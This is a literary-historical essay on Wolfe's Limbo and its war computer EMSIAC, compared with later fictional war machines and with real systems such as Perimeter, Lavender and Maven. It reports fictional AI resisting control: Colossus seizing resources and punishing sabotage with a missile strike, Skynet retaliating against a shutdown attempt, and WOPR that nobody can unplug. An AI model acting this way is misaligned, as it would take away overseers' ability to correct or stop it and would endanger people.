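# Bernard Wolfe's "Limbo" and the fictions of machine-run war

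## What is EMSIAC, and where did Wolfe get the idea?

*Limbo*, published by Random House in 1952, is a satirical novel by the American writer Bernard Wolfe (1915–1985). Most of the story takes place in 1990, years after a third world war in which two computers, both called EMSIAC, directed the opposing sides. Each planned its side's whole war and printed out orders that the soldiers obeyed. Several later, much better-known works share the theme, including the films *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) and the novel *Colossus* (1966). *Limbo* has had few readers or critics by comparison, but *EMSIAC Wars* (Ryder 2020) argues that it bears directly on present disputes about drones and autonomous weapons.

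*Limbo* was Wolfe's only science fiction novel. He took a psychology degree at Yale in 1935, spent two years in the merchant marine and worked for a time in Mexico as secretary to the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wolfe, Bernard* also lists him as a war correspondent and newsreel editor. The machine already appears, spelled Emsiac, in *Self Portrait*, a long story that the magazine *Galaxy* published in 1951, shortly before the novel came out.

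The novel's hero, Dr Martine, is a military brain surgeon who deserts on October 19, 1972. He steals a plane and settles on an unmapped island in the Indian Ocean, where the people perform a kind of lobotomy on anyone who shows aggression. In 1990 a party of athletes with artificial arms and legs lands on the island, and Martine goes home to find out what has happened there. The United States has shrunk to an interior region, the Inland Strip, because the war obliterated both coasts. Under its ruling creed, Immob (short for immobilization), men have their limbs cut off so that they can never fight again, and those who give up more limbs rank higher. The creed comes from Martine's own war diary. Laz (2012) recounts in *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo* that Martine had joked there that people so fond of suffering might volunteer for amputation and skip the war. A colleague named Helder found the diary,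 turned the joke into a programme and became president. Most amputees now wear powered limbs that make them stronger than before. The Inland Strip and its Eastern rival compete for the rare metal that the limbs require, and at the 1990 Olympic Games the Eastern athletes start a second war, without any EMSIAC, by opening fire from guns built into their arms.

In an afterword, Wolfe said he was not trying to predict 1990 and described the book as a "grab bag of ideas" current at mid-century. EMSIAC fits that description because nearly every idea behind it was already in print when he wrote.

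### From chess to war

The mathematics came from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book on the theory of games appeared in 1944. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other players choose. Chess suits this analysis because chance plays no part after the players draw for colours, and each player can see everything the other has done. Every chess position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly, though this result gives no practical way of finding out which.

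Wolfe's idea for the machine came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) named the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Cybernetics treats a nervous system and an electronic circuit as the same kind of thing because both take in information, act on it, and adjust their next action according to the result. In a closing note, which MIT Libraries (2011) quotes, Wiener asked whether anyone could build a chess-playing machine, and whether the ability to play marks an essential difference between machine and mind. He sketched such a machine and thought it might well be as good a player as most people.

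Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories then worked out how to do it. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began by ruling out perfect play. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a single move by each side already gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A computer that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The machine would therefore have to look a few moves ahead and estimate. Shannon's rough formula scores a position P from White's side by comparing the two armies, one kind of piece at a time:

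f(P) = Σ wᵢ(nᵢ − mᵢ) + smaller terms

Here nᵢ is the number of pieces of kind i that White has, mᵢ is the number that Black has, and wᵢ is the weight of that kind: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or a bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen and 200 for the king. Σ means that the machine adds up the results for all six kinds. The smaller terms cover weak pawns and freedom of movement. The king's weight is greater than everything else together, so checkmate outweighs any other gain.

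To choose a move, the machine lists its own options and the opponent's possible replies to each. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, so it plays the move whose worst outcome is the least bad. In Shannon's worked example, three possible moves have worst outcomes of +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the first. The calculation depends on having an opponent who replies, a point Wolfe would emphasize.

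Shannon said that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he wanted to use it as a way into harder problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow. The sixth, listed between machines that translate languages and machines that orchestrate a melody, was a machine for "making strategic decisions in simplified military operations". Shannon believed that all eight were possible in the immediate future. His popular account of the same work, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), opens with nonmilitary examples: translation, circuit design, air traffic and telephone calls.

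The word "simplified" matters because Shannon's design was for chess, which he chose for its sharply defined moves and goal. He contrasted chess with Kriegspiel, a variant in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Real war is at best like Kriegspiel without agreed rules, and the chess design does not deal with hidden forces, false reports or disputes over what counts as winning.

Others went from chess-playing machines to machines with power over people just as quickly. On December 28, 1948, only weeks after *Cybernetics* came out, the Dominican priest Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in *Le Monde* under a headline about a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), Dubarle grouped chess-playing machines with anti-aircraft predictors and machines for running banks, and imagined a world administered entirely by calculation.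 No evidence links the article to Wolfe.

Wiener was uneasy about where his science would lead. He had worked on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War, and afterwards he openly refused to do any more military work. When Wolfe wrote *Limbo*, he can have known only the first edition of Wiener's popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), because Wiener reorganized it in 1954, two years after the novel appeared. Steve Heims, a biographer of Wiener who introduced a later reprint, quotes passages from the first edition. In them, Wiener said he wanted to warn against the selfish exploitation of machines in fields that had belonged to people, and he protested against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. Heims found the 1954 text more philosophical and missed the bluntness of the original.

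Wolfe believed that Wiener had also warned, before *Limbo*, that a chess machine might end up running a war. In Wolfe's *Self Portrait*, a character who has just described a strategy computer says "Wiener warned this might happen, and he was right." That line was in print in November 1951, so Wolfe cannot have taken the warning from the 1954 revision. He most likely met it in the 1950 book, though *Cybernetics* is the only title of Wiener's that he listed in *Limbo*'s afterword, as Hayles (1999) notes in *How We Became Posthuman*.

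### The machine in "Self Portrait"

The story is told as a diary from the last three months of 1959. Its writer, Oliver Parks, has just joined a government cybernetics institute at Princeton. He is an able engineer and a prig, and he badly wants to join a secret department known as MS. His boss assigns him to work on artificial legs instead. His test subject is Kujack, a veteran who lost both legs to a land mine in Korea. Len Ellsom, an old classmate and rival who works in MS, drinks too much and talks about his work.

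Over beer, Len tells Parks how MS came about. His account starts with real people in their real order, von Neumann and Morgenstern, then Wiener, then Shannon. The rest is Wolfe's invention. Len joins Shannon at Bell in 1953, and at first their machine can beat only poor players. They keep improving it, Washington takes over the project, and in 1955 the machine plays the world champion, Fortunescu, for four hours and wins every game while a delegation of senior military officers watches. (In reality this took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.) Len gets drunk that night. He explains that he is a terrible chess player and has helped make something that can do what his own brain never could.

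Shannon had foreseen that situation and found it rather funny. He wrote that the machine might well defeat the person who programmed it, and that a programmer who minded could always weaken it by making it look fewer moves ahead. Len can't do this because the machine no longer belongs to him.

By Len's account, the generals saw the machine as a solution to a problem. Mechanized war was the most complicated game people had invented, with populations for pawns, and no number of human brains could control it any longer. The General Staff therefore had to be mechanized "along with everything else". This is an argument for delegation, which means handing a decision to a machine, whether by law, design or habit. The claim that war has become too complicated for people has some force, since modern war does swamp commanders with information. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that a machine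 good at chess will be good at war, which neither Len nor the generals defend. Len says the machine would oversee a single manoeuvre at first, later perhaps a campaign, and eventually perhaps a global war.

He says the machine would take in reports from all units on all fronts, work out an overall strategy, revise it from moment to moment, and send each unit its tactical orders. Len's friend Steve Lundy, a well-read drifter, has guessed the secret and coined the name. ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s, was the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer. Lundy's machine would be a Strategy Integrator and Computer, and the MS in Emsiac is plainly military strategy, so the full name is presumably Electronic Military Strategy Integrator and Computer.

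Parks is thrilled, and suggests that such a tool might do away with war. Len replies with Lundy's scheme for exactly that, "International Mushroom Day". It assumes that every industrial country will soon own an Emsiac of about equal quality, and it runs as follows:

1. A cold war between countries A and B reaches the point of showdown, and each country has its Emsiac calculate the best date for opening hostilities.
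2. Equally good machines will arrive at the same date. If they differ slightly, diplomats settle on a compromise.
3. On the day, crowds gather around the machine in each capital for speeches, choral singing and mass dancing, and then withdraw to a safe distance.
4. The leading cyberneticists of each country take off and drop all their atom and hydrogen bombs on the machines, at the same moment in both countries.
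5. Everyone goes back to work on new machines and new bombs, and the countries repeat the ceremony every few years, as the diplomatic situation requires.

Parks objects at once that country B could make a show of destroying one Emsiac and one set of bombs while keeping others hidden, so country A might be throwing away its defences. The objection is sound, because any disarmament treaty has to solve the problem of verification and Lundy's plan does not. Len doesn't offer a solution either. He calls Parks a Boy Scout and passes out. Wolfe's joke depends on Parks being right, because two countries that trusted each other enough to hold Mushroom Day would not need it.

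Len and Kujack produce a second scheme some weeks later, also over beer. They object that war, like a steamroller, flattens people without their consent. Their remedy is for the two sides to pool their Emsiacs before any fighting begins. The machines would compute each country's expected dead and wounded, with the wounded broken down by eyes, arms and legs. Each country would then call for volunteers to fill its quota. A man might give his left arm up to the elbow in return for free restaurant meals and a blonde on Saturdays, with robot actuaries setting the rate of exchange. The losses would exactly match those of a shooting war, but nobody could complain of being a victim.

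The idea for Immob comes from this story. Martine's diary in *Limbo* contains the same joke, in places almost word for word, including the phrase about Marx corrected by Freud. The one large difference is that a computer sets the number of limbs each side owes in the story, while in the novel the computers are gone by the time the cutting starts and people do it to themselves.

The diary ends badly for everyone who had doubts. Security men arrest Len and Lundy, and Parks gives evidence against Len. Parks delays Kujack's arrest until after the press conference for the new legs. On Christmas Day he asks the boss for a place in MS and leaves thinking he has it, so the strategy machine will pass to the only man in the story who was never afraid of it.

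### How EMSIAC works in the novel

In *Limbo*, Martine gives a shorter history of the machine in his war diary, in passages that Ryder quotes. "Games specialists" first turned ENIAC into a chess champion. They then moved on to military strategy, and had that problem "licked by the mid-sixties". By 1972 there are two EMSIACs on opposite sides of the world, each in a single place and directing all the forces of its own side.

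In the novel, Wolfe dwells on the machine's output. Martine's medical unit is somewhere in Africa, with "EMSIAC batting out instructions to us on the ticker tape", the paper strip that used to carry stock prices. The image was familiar. In January 1950, the cover of *Time* magazine had shown a computer in a naval officer's uniform, reading tape and giving commands. Ryder mentions the cover as a sign of the public mood but does not say that Wolfe copied it.

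Military people now speak of keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve a machine's action before it happens. In EMSIAC's war, nobody has that task. The pilots and surgeons receive orders and carry them out, as does the worst killer in the book, a bomber pilot whom Martine nicknames Babyface. Martine discovers that refusal is still physically possible. He writes in his diary that his "unrobotized side, said no".

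When he takes off without orders, with no plan beyond getting away, the cockpit printer produces an order to desist, and he smashes it. In Hayles's account he also rips out cables and wrecks a control box, because EMSIAC is trying to bring the plane back to base. The machine could apparently do more to an aircraft than send it messages. Breaking the equipment frees him and very probably saves his life, since bombs fall on the base soon after he leaves.

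The war stops when one EMSIAC goes out of action and the other then stops too. Wolfe explains that each machine was only a chess player. It could handle any situation as long as it faced an opponent of its own kind, but "it was built to play a two-handed game, not solitaire".

Ryder does not accept this. He argues that the object of a war is to win it. If a side that has staked everything on a computer loses that computer, its forces are crippled, and the surviving EMSIAC should win. He adds that war was never much like chess, because the two sides never start with equal forces on an even field. He also asks why such powerful machines did not foresee an attack on themselves or guard against it, and why nobody had brought them down sooner if a single desertion could set off their downfall.

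Shannon's design partly supports Wolfe, but Ryder has the stronger case on the engineering. A machine of Shannon's type picks its move by working through the opponent's replies, so with no replies to consider it has nothing to calculate. Wolfe had understood that much of what he was borrowing. But a chess program also has to recognize the end of a game, which is why Shannon gave the king its huge value, and a war computer built on the same lines would need some equivalent of checkmate. One could answer for Wolfe that the loss of the enemy's EMSIAC is not checkmate, because the enemy's army is still in the field and only the player has gone. A chess machine would then sit idle for ever, because it moves only after the other side has moved. But nobody has to take turns in war, and a computer that could run a war for years would have had to cope with that from the first day.

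He also suggests that Wolfe may have meant the flaw. The novel spends little time on the computer war and much more on the people who obeyed, and its recurring argument is that they blame EMSIAC to avoid blaming themselves. On this reading, machines that collapse so easily, and do nothing to save themselves, have inherited the self-destructive streak of the people who built them. *Self Portrait* lends this some support. Wolfe gave Parks a good objection to Mushroom Day and had Len brush it aside, so he could see a flaw in a scheme of his own and leave it in for the sake of the joke. The afterword to *Limbo* is less helpful. Wolfe wrote there that he had not the slightest idea what 1990 would really look like, which could explain a careless mistake about the machine as easily as a deliberate one.

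## How do the machines of "Dr. Strangelove", "Colossus", "WarGames" and "The Terminator" differ from EMSIAC?

EMSIAC runs a long war by sending orders to human soldiers, and none of the later machines does this. The Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* can only explode. Colossus keeps the peace by threatening to use nuclear weapons, WOPR in *WarGames* simulates a war and nearly starts a real one, and Skynet in *The Terminator* fights people instead of commanding them. The stories also differ in why people trust the machine and in what anyone can still do once it is running.

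### The Doomsday Machine

In Stanley Kubrick's "Dr. Strangelove" (1964), a human starts the war. General Jack D. Ripper, who commands an American bomber base, believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot, and he sends his planes to attack the Soviet Union. He can do this because an emergency plan lets a senior officer order retaliation if an attack has killed everyone above him. When President Muffley telephones the Soviet premier to warn him, he learns that the Soviets have built a device that will kill all human and animal life in response to a nuclear attack.

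In "Dr. Strangelove", the Soviet ambassador describes some fifty enormous hydrogen bombs, cased in "cobalt thorium G", that would surround the earth with a radioactive cloud for 93 years. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that a complex of computers holds on tape "a specific and clearly defined set of circumstances" and sets off the bombs when those circumstances arise. Shannon's chess machine compares possible moves, whereas this system only checks whether a condition is true.

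The Soviets built the Doomsday Machine in "Dr. Strangelove" partly to save money. It cost a small fraction of one year's defence spending, and the public wanted nylons and washing machines. The deciding factor was a report in the *New York Times* that the Americans were working on something similar, which made the Soviets afraid of a "doomsday gap". President Muffley had approved no such project. Strangelove had commissioned a study and decided the idea was impractical.

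Strangelove also explains why the machine has to be automatic. Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat, and a threat to destroy the world is hard to believe, because leaders who carried it out after an attack would gain nothing and would kill their own survivors. They can make the threat credible by giving up the choice beforehand. The machine also explodes if anyone tries to disarm it, because an enemy who knew it could be switched off might hope that someone would do so.

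The enemy also has to know that the machine exists, but the Soviets were not going to announce it until the following Monday. Lindley (2009), in teaching notes on the film, grants that condemning the device for a single slip may be unfair, but thinks the film still discredits it by showing its dangers. Ripper is a better reason to condemn it than the secrecy, because deterrence works on people who weigh consequences, and a general with his delusions might well have attacked even after an announcement.

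On the American side, people can still try to stop the attack. Ripper's deputy, Mandrake, works out the recall code, and nearly all the surviving bombers turn back. One plane with a damaged radio flies on, and its crew manage to drop their bomb. On the Soviet side nobody has a decision left to make, and the film ends with a montage of nuclear explosions.

Steve Anderson's *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* compares Kubrick's film with Sidney Lumet's serious treatment of accidental nuclear war from the same year. In *Fail Safe*, a technical malfunction sends the bombers to attack, and the pilots refuse to listen even when their families plead by radio. Anderson calls such soldiers an extension of a faulty apparatus, which also describes most of the people who serve EMSIAC. He also points out that Strangelove proposes letting a computer choose who will survive in the mineshafts,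 which would spare officials that decision.

Kubrick comes closest to Wolfe in his view of people. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Dr Strangelove*, the film's central idea is that Armageddon attracts the people whose job is to prevent it. In a passage of *Limbo* that Ryder quotes, Martine looks back and sees everyone he knew, himself included, as "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains" whose private wars the big machine had only combined.

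### Colossus

D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, published *Colossus* in 1966. In the novel, the president of the United States of North America gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains permanent control of the country's nuclear weapons. He is glad to be rid of the burden and dismisses the doubts of the computer's designer, Charles Forbin. The Dissolve's *Part Eight* quotes the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, on the machine's great merit, which is that it "knows no fear, no hate, no envy". Jones's president wants a machine because human feelings make the weapons too dangerous, whereas Wolfe's generals wanted one because war had become too complicated for human brains.

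Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two start with simple mathematics and are soon exchanging theories beyond human knowledge. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to stop the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but too late to save thousands of people. Forbin and his Soviet counterpart then plan to disable the warheads secretly during routine maintenance. Colossus detects the sabotage and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles as punishment. It tells Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the last word of the novel is "Never?"

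Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a close reading of the film, finds that Colossus keeps pursuing its original goal of preventing war, with no sign that it can question that goal. Its makers' mistake was not to limit how it could pursue it. At first Colossus can launch the missiles but not aim them. It then demands cameras, a voice, new targets and finally a larger computer complex, and it has people killed when they get in the way. Sci-fi Interfaces calls this instrumental convergence, an AI research term for the way very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and improving oneself.

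Sci-fi Interfaces finds it hard to believe that engineers would build such a machine with no way to unplug it. Anderson's essay on *Colossus* likewise finds the president's complacency bizarre. Strangelove's argument partly explains the missing switch, since a government that wants an unstoppable deterrent has a reason to leave it out. It does not explain why Forbin, who had doubts from the start, made no provision in case they proved right. Anderson notes that Forbin and the other designers largely escape blame in the film.

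### WOPR

*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, opens in an underground missile silo, where two officers receive an order to launch without knowing that it is a drill. The senior man takes his hand off his key and says he is sorry, while his junior points a gun at him. Many other crews fail the same test. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) quotes the computer specialist John McKittrick's explanation that "they knew what it meant to turn the key". He proposes taking people "out of the loop", and a computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response) takes over the crews' job. General Beringer objects and wants "our boys" to keep the decision, as We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) recounts.

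WOPR also plans. It fights the Third World War as a game all day, every day. It "estimates Soviet responses to our responses to their responses", counts the dead and looks for ways to improve the score. Shannon's chess program worked in much the same way, though WOPR also learns from its games. The film's writers knew that war could also be modelled on poker, which, unlike chess, has hidden information. In the film, McKittrick and WOPR's inventor, Stephen Falken, have written "Poker and Armageddon", an article about bluffing in a nuclear standoff.

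In "WarGames", a teenage hacker, David Lightman, gets into WOPR while looking for computer games. He chooses Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. Staff at American air defence headquarters mistake the simulated attack on their screens for a real one. When David asks whether this is a game or real, the program replies, "What's the difference?" Mandel quotes Paul Edwards's remark in *The Closed World* (1996), a history of computers in the Cold War, that the program has "neither comprehension of, nor stakes in, reality". It has no hostility toward anyone and is only trying to win the game.

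David and Falken avert the first danger by persuading the commanders not to launch unless real warheads land, and the bases that should have been destroyed report that they are unharmed. WOPR then tries to finish its game by finding the launch codes itself. The missile crews who might have refused to launch are gone. No one can unplug WOPR either, because the missiles will launch if it stops working.

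Falken and David have WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself. Perfect play always gives a draw, and the game is small enough for a computer to discover this quickly. WOPR then tests all its war plans, finds no winner in any, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

At the end of *WarGames*, WOPR concludes that nuclear war has no winner, but only because the film lets it treat every exchange as a draw. Mandel connects the film with PD-59, a directive of President Carter's that the American press took as a plan for a winnable nuclear war. A machine that counts the dead and tries to improve the score should be able to rank one disaster above another, and then some of its wars would have winners. General Turgidson ranks disasters this way in *Dr. Strangelove*, where he recommends a full attack because it would leave twenty million Americans dead instead of 150 million. With his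 scoring, WOPR's search might have ended in a launch.

### Skynet

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) says little about its war computer. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, briefly describes defence network computers that were new, powerful, connected to everything and "trusted to run it all". The system "got smart", saw all people as a threat, not just those on the other side, and chose extermination "in a microsecond". A nuclear war followed, then decades of killing by machines. Reese doesn't explain why anyone trusted the system, and he mentions no attempt to turn it off.

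Those details come from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). The company Cyberdyne puts its computers into stealth bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews. Because of that record, Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997, and removes human decisions from strategic defence. It becomes self-aware on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia because it knows that Russia will fire back at the United States. The sequel therefore gives Skynet a motive, self-defence, and a plan that relies on Russia's deterrent working as promised.

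Of the five machines, Skynet has the clearest aims of its own. It tries to exterminate people, which nobody asked it to do and which is not part of any defence task. In the first film, a human resistance defeats it in 2029, after most of humanity has died. Skynet sends a killer robot back to 1984 to prevent the birth of the resistance's leader. The film ends with the robot destroyed and the nuclear war still to come. In the sequel, the characters hope to prevent Skynet's creation by destroying Cyberdyne's research.

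Later summaries tend to confuse these versions. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science* treats *The Terminator* as a continuation of *Colossus* and describes Skynet as a system for protecting mankind and maintaining world peace. That is Colossus's task, and Reese mentions nothing like it in his speech.

### The five machines side by side

| Machine | Why people hand over the decision | What they hand over | Does it have aims of its own? | Can anyone refuse or stop it? | How the story ends |
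|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMSIAC (1952) | War is too complicated for human commanders | Each side's whole war, through orders to soldiers | No, it plays to win | Soldiers can disobey, but few do | One machine fails and the other stops |
| Doomsday Machine (1964) | It is cheap, and a human choice would weaken the threat | Retaliation only | No | No, tampering sets it off | It explodes |
| Colossus (1966) | It has no emotions | All the country's nuclear weapons | It keeps its assigned goal but picks its own means | No, sabotage fails | It rules the world |
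| WOPR (1983) | Missile crews would not launch | Launching the missiles, and much of the planning | No, it plays to win | Commanders can wait, but nobody can unplug it | It learns that nobody can win |
| Skynet (1984) | Unexplained in 1984; a perfect record in the 1991 sequel | Strategic defence | Yes, extermination | Only by war; in the sequel, a shutdown attempt provokes it | People defeat it after a nuclear war |

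### What happens when people refuse

Martine can desert because EMSIAC has to work through people, and his desertion begins the machine's fall. In *WarGames*, the crews refuse first, and the authorities respond by installing a machine that cannot refuse. Wolfe treated refusal as the human power that might end a computer's war, and Badham's film shows how an institution that noticed this power could remove it.

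McKittrick has a real argument. If the Soviets knew that many American crews would not fire, the American deterrent would be weaker, which is Strangelove's point about credibility again. But the argument assumes that the order to launch will be correct. *WarGames* makes hesitation right by making the attack false, and a story about a real attack could have made the hesitant officer look like a fool. The plot does show an imbalance, because a commander who waits through a false alarm loses nothing, while one who launches cannot take it back.

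Isaac Asimov had already written a story in which people refuse in secret. "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) takes place just after Earth has defeated the alien Denebians, apparently with the help of a giant computer called Multivac. As three leaders talk over the victory, the chief programmer admits that he altered Multivac's input data because he didn't trust the reports. A colleague admits that he altered its results because the machine was short of staff and spare parts. The executive director then reveals that he ignored the results and made the major decisions by tossing a coin.

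Multivac therefore had no effect on the war, though it gets the credit, whereas the machine in *Limbo* gets the blame. That blame is the basis of what one may call the novel's scapegoat argument. In both stories the machine draws attention away from the people who acted. Asimov's leaders kept control, but they did so secretly, which was hardly a safeguard because the public could not have known who was making the decisions or how badly.

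### Rivals and partners

Each EMSIAC requires the other as an opponent. Colossus and Guardian are also built for opposite sides, but they unite almost at once. Anderson writes that Colossus destroys Guardian after their data merge. In the film, however, the machine announces that the two have fused, and Sci-fi Interfaces also describes a merger.

The difference follows from the machines' goals. In chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In Shannon's scoring formula, for example, exchanging the two armies turns a score of +5 into −5. Two machines built only to win such a game have no reason to cooperate, so Wolfe's EMSIACs could not have formed an alliance unless their goals had first changed. Two machines can share the goal of preventing war, however, and each can pursue it better with the other's missiles.

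In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), as Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000) describes it, American, Russian and Chinese supercomputers are already waging a thermonuclear war when they merge into one conscious being, which kills everyone except five people whom it keeps to torture. Like EMSIAC, the computers start out running a war, and like Colossus and Guardian, they unite, but their motive is hatred.

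Unlike EMSIAC, WOPR can play both sides of a game, so it needs neither a rival nor a partner. In *WarGames*, its games against itself prevent a nuclear war.

### Did any of these works borrow from "Limbo"?

Franklin presents *Colossus* and Ellison's story as examples of a 1960s fashion for stories about computers that seize power or destroy humanity. He discusses *Dr. Strangelove* alongside Kubrick's other computer film, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and places *WarGames* among the stories of hacking and networks that followed in the 1980s. Mandel notes that *WarGames* can be read as a natural successor to *Dr. Strangelove*. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) remarks that *Colossus* could be the start of the Terminator series, but this is a comment on their similar plots, not evidence that Cameron borrowed from it.

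Edwards offers a broader category, the "closed world" drama, which is modeled on the siege and driven by war. The conflict outside is matched by conflict within the characters' minds. The closed world includes both the sealed rooms and the whole field of conflict around them. Kubrick's War Room and the mountain headquarters in *WarGames* fit easily. *Limbo* fits only in part, because Martine is divided against himself but Wolfe lets him fly out of the war.

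Kubrick's film is loosely adapted from Peter George's thriller *Red Alert* (1958), and George helped write the script. He also sued over the novel *Fail-Safe*, which closely resembled his own, and the case was settled. The 1970 film of *Colossus* is based on Jones's novel. *WarGames* began in 1979 as a script about a dying scientist and a gifted boy, after one of its writers saw a television programme featuring Stephen Hawking. The writers added computers and the military later, after meeting Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute.

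Nothing shows that *Limbo* influenced any of the later works. Franklin's survey leaves out Wolfe, though it includes Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, another 1952 novel about rule by computer, which Ryder pairs with *Limbo*. A simpler explanation for the resemblances is that all these writers could draw on the same public ideas. Von Neumann's game theory is behind both EMSIAC and WOPR, and he is usually counted among the models for the character Dr. Strangelove.

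## What did "Limbo" foresee about handing lethal decisions to machines?

*Limbo* is more useful for its account of how people explain their obedience to a machine than for its predictions about war computers, which have a mixed record. Wolfe's account of blame still applies to drones and AI targeting tools, though it needs some correction.

### The scapegoat argument

Martine sets out the scapegoat argument in his war diary, in passages that Ryder quotes. It runs roughly as follows:

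1. People design and build EMSIAC.
2. EMSIAC prints orders, and people carry them out.
3. They could refuse, as Martine proves by deserting.
4. They nevertheless say that the machine "robbed" them of decision and "made" them slaves.
5. They can then think of themselves as victims and never examine their own part in the war.

Martine puts both words in inverted commas because he believes neither. Helder overlooks the inverted commas when he bases Immob on Martine's diary, and his followers keep their habit of obeying. Helder stockpiles weapons while preaching peace, and by the end Martine decides that "Helder had become EMSIAC".

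Wolfe pushed the idea further. According to the diary, man had to invent EMSIAC so that he could "go on feeling sorry for himself". This claim draws on the theories of Edmund Bergler, a psychoanalyst who thought everyone unconsciously wants to suffer. Those theories are long discredited, but the argument works without them, since the ordinary wish to avoid guilt or punishment is motive enough to blame a machine.

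Ryder also draws on the French theorist René Girard's work on ritual sacrifice, in which a scapegoat must resemble the group closely enough to carry its guilt but differ enough to be cast out. A "mechanical brain" meets both conditions. A person can also be the scapegoat. While Martine operates on the bomber pilot Babyface, he reflects that a man in that state needs something living to blame, and offers himself as "his personal EMSIAC".

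The third step is the weakest, because few soldiers have Martine's means of escape. Most who refuse an order face a court martial, and a lone refusal changes little if everyone else obeys. The argument is also more about guilt than causes. A machine that combines the efforts of many "little EMSIACs" may make a war far worse, even if people bear all the guilt.

### Do drones reverse the argument?

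Ryder argues that drone warfare reverses the pattern. In *Limbo*, people blame the machine for their own actions, whereas the operator of a Predator or Reaper drone serves as a human alibi for the machine. Computers do most of the work, he writes, and commanders keep a human in the loop to take responsibility. But the operator's job is to kill, and the agencies involved have to justify their budgets, so everything encourages the operator to approve a strike. The operator is still blameworthy because refusing remains remotely possible.

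This fairly describes any arrangement in which a person can formally refuse but lacks the time, information or standing to do so. It fits Ryder's own example less well. Crews fly Predators and Reapers by remote control, and analysts and commanders choose the targets, so an operator who takes the blame for a bad strike is mostly covering for other people.

AI tools that propose targets come closer to what Ryder has in mind. Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to check each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that those reports are probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. If so, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the threshold, and blaming the operator or the software hides that person's role.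 Ryder allows for this when he quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou on the "decision about the decision", the choice of a value that fixes every later automatic choice.

Ryder is less convincing when he claims that soldiers and drones are alike because both are "merely programmed" to obey. On this view, a soldier who hesitates to shoot is a failed program. Ryder's own example of Alexander Blackman counts against this claim. Blackman, a British Royal Marine, shot a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan in 2011. A court martial convicted him of murder in 2013, and an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter in 2017. Ryder suggests that the military would have preferred a strictly robotic marine. But the rule Blackman broke protects wounded enemies, so following it would have been humane.

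Soldiers also have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. Ryder mentions the Nuremberg trials and calls it a paradox that armies demand robotic obedience and may then punish it. This puts real strain on soldiers, but the duty only makes sense for someone who can understand an order and judge it. Engineers can program a conventional system to refuse some orders, but they decide which ones. Soldiers also differ from one another. Martine and Babyface serve the same EMSIAC and only Martine deserts, whereas a software error can recur in every aircraft that runs the software.

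### Has war become too fast and complicated for people?

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command for a narrower reason than Wolfe's generals had. American missiles might have killed the leadership in Moscow before anyone could order retaliation, and the Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was a way to retaliate even then. The journalist David Hoffman described it in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009):

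1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to fire, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

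Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

Perimeter supports Wolfe's point about speed but not his point about complexity. It does no planning and only tests a few conditions, much like Dr. Strangelove's Doomsday Machine, except that people would make the final decision, with very little information and nobody to consult. But the system might make accidental war less likely, because a leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once.

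Complexity is the better argument for the American military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

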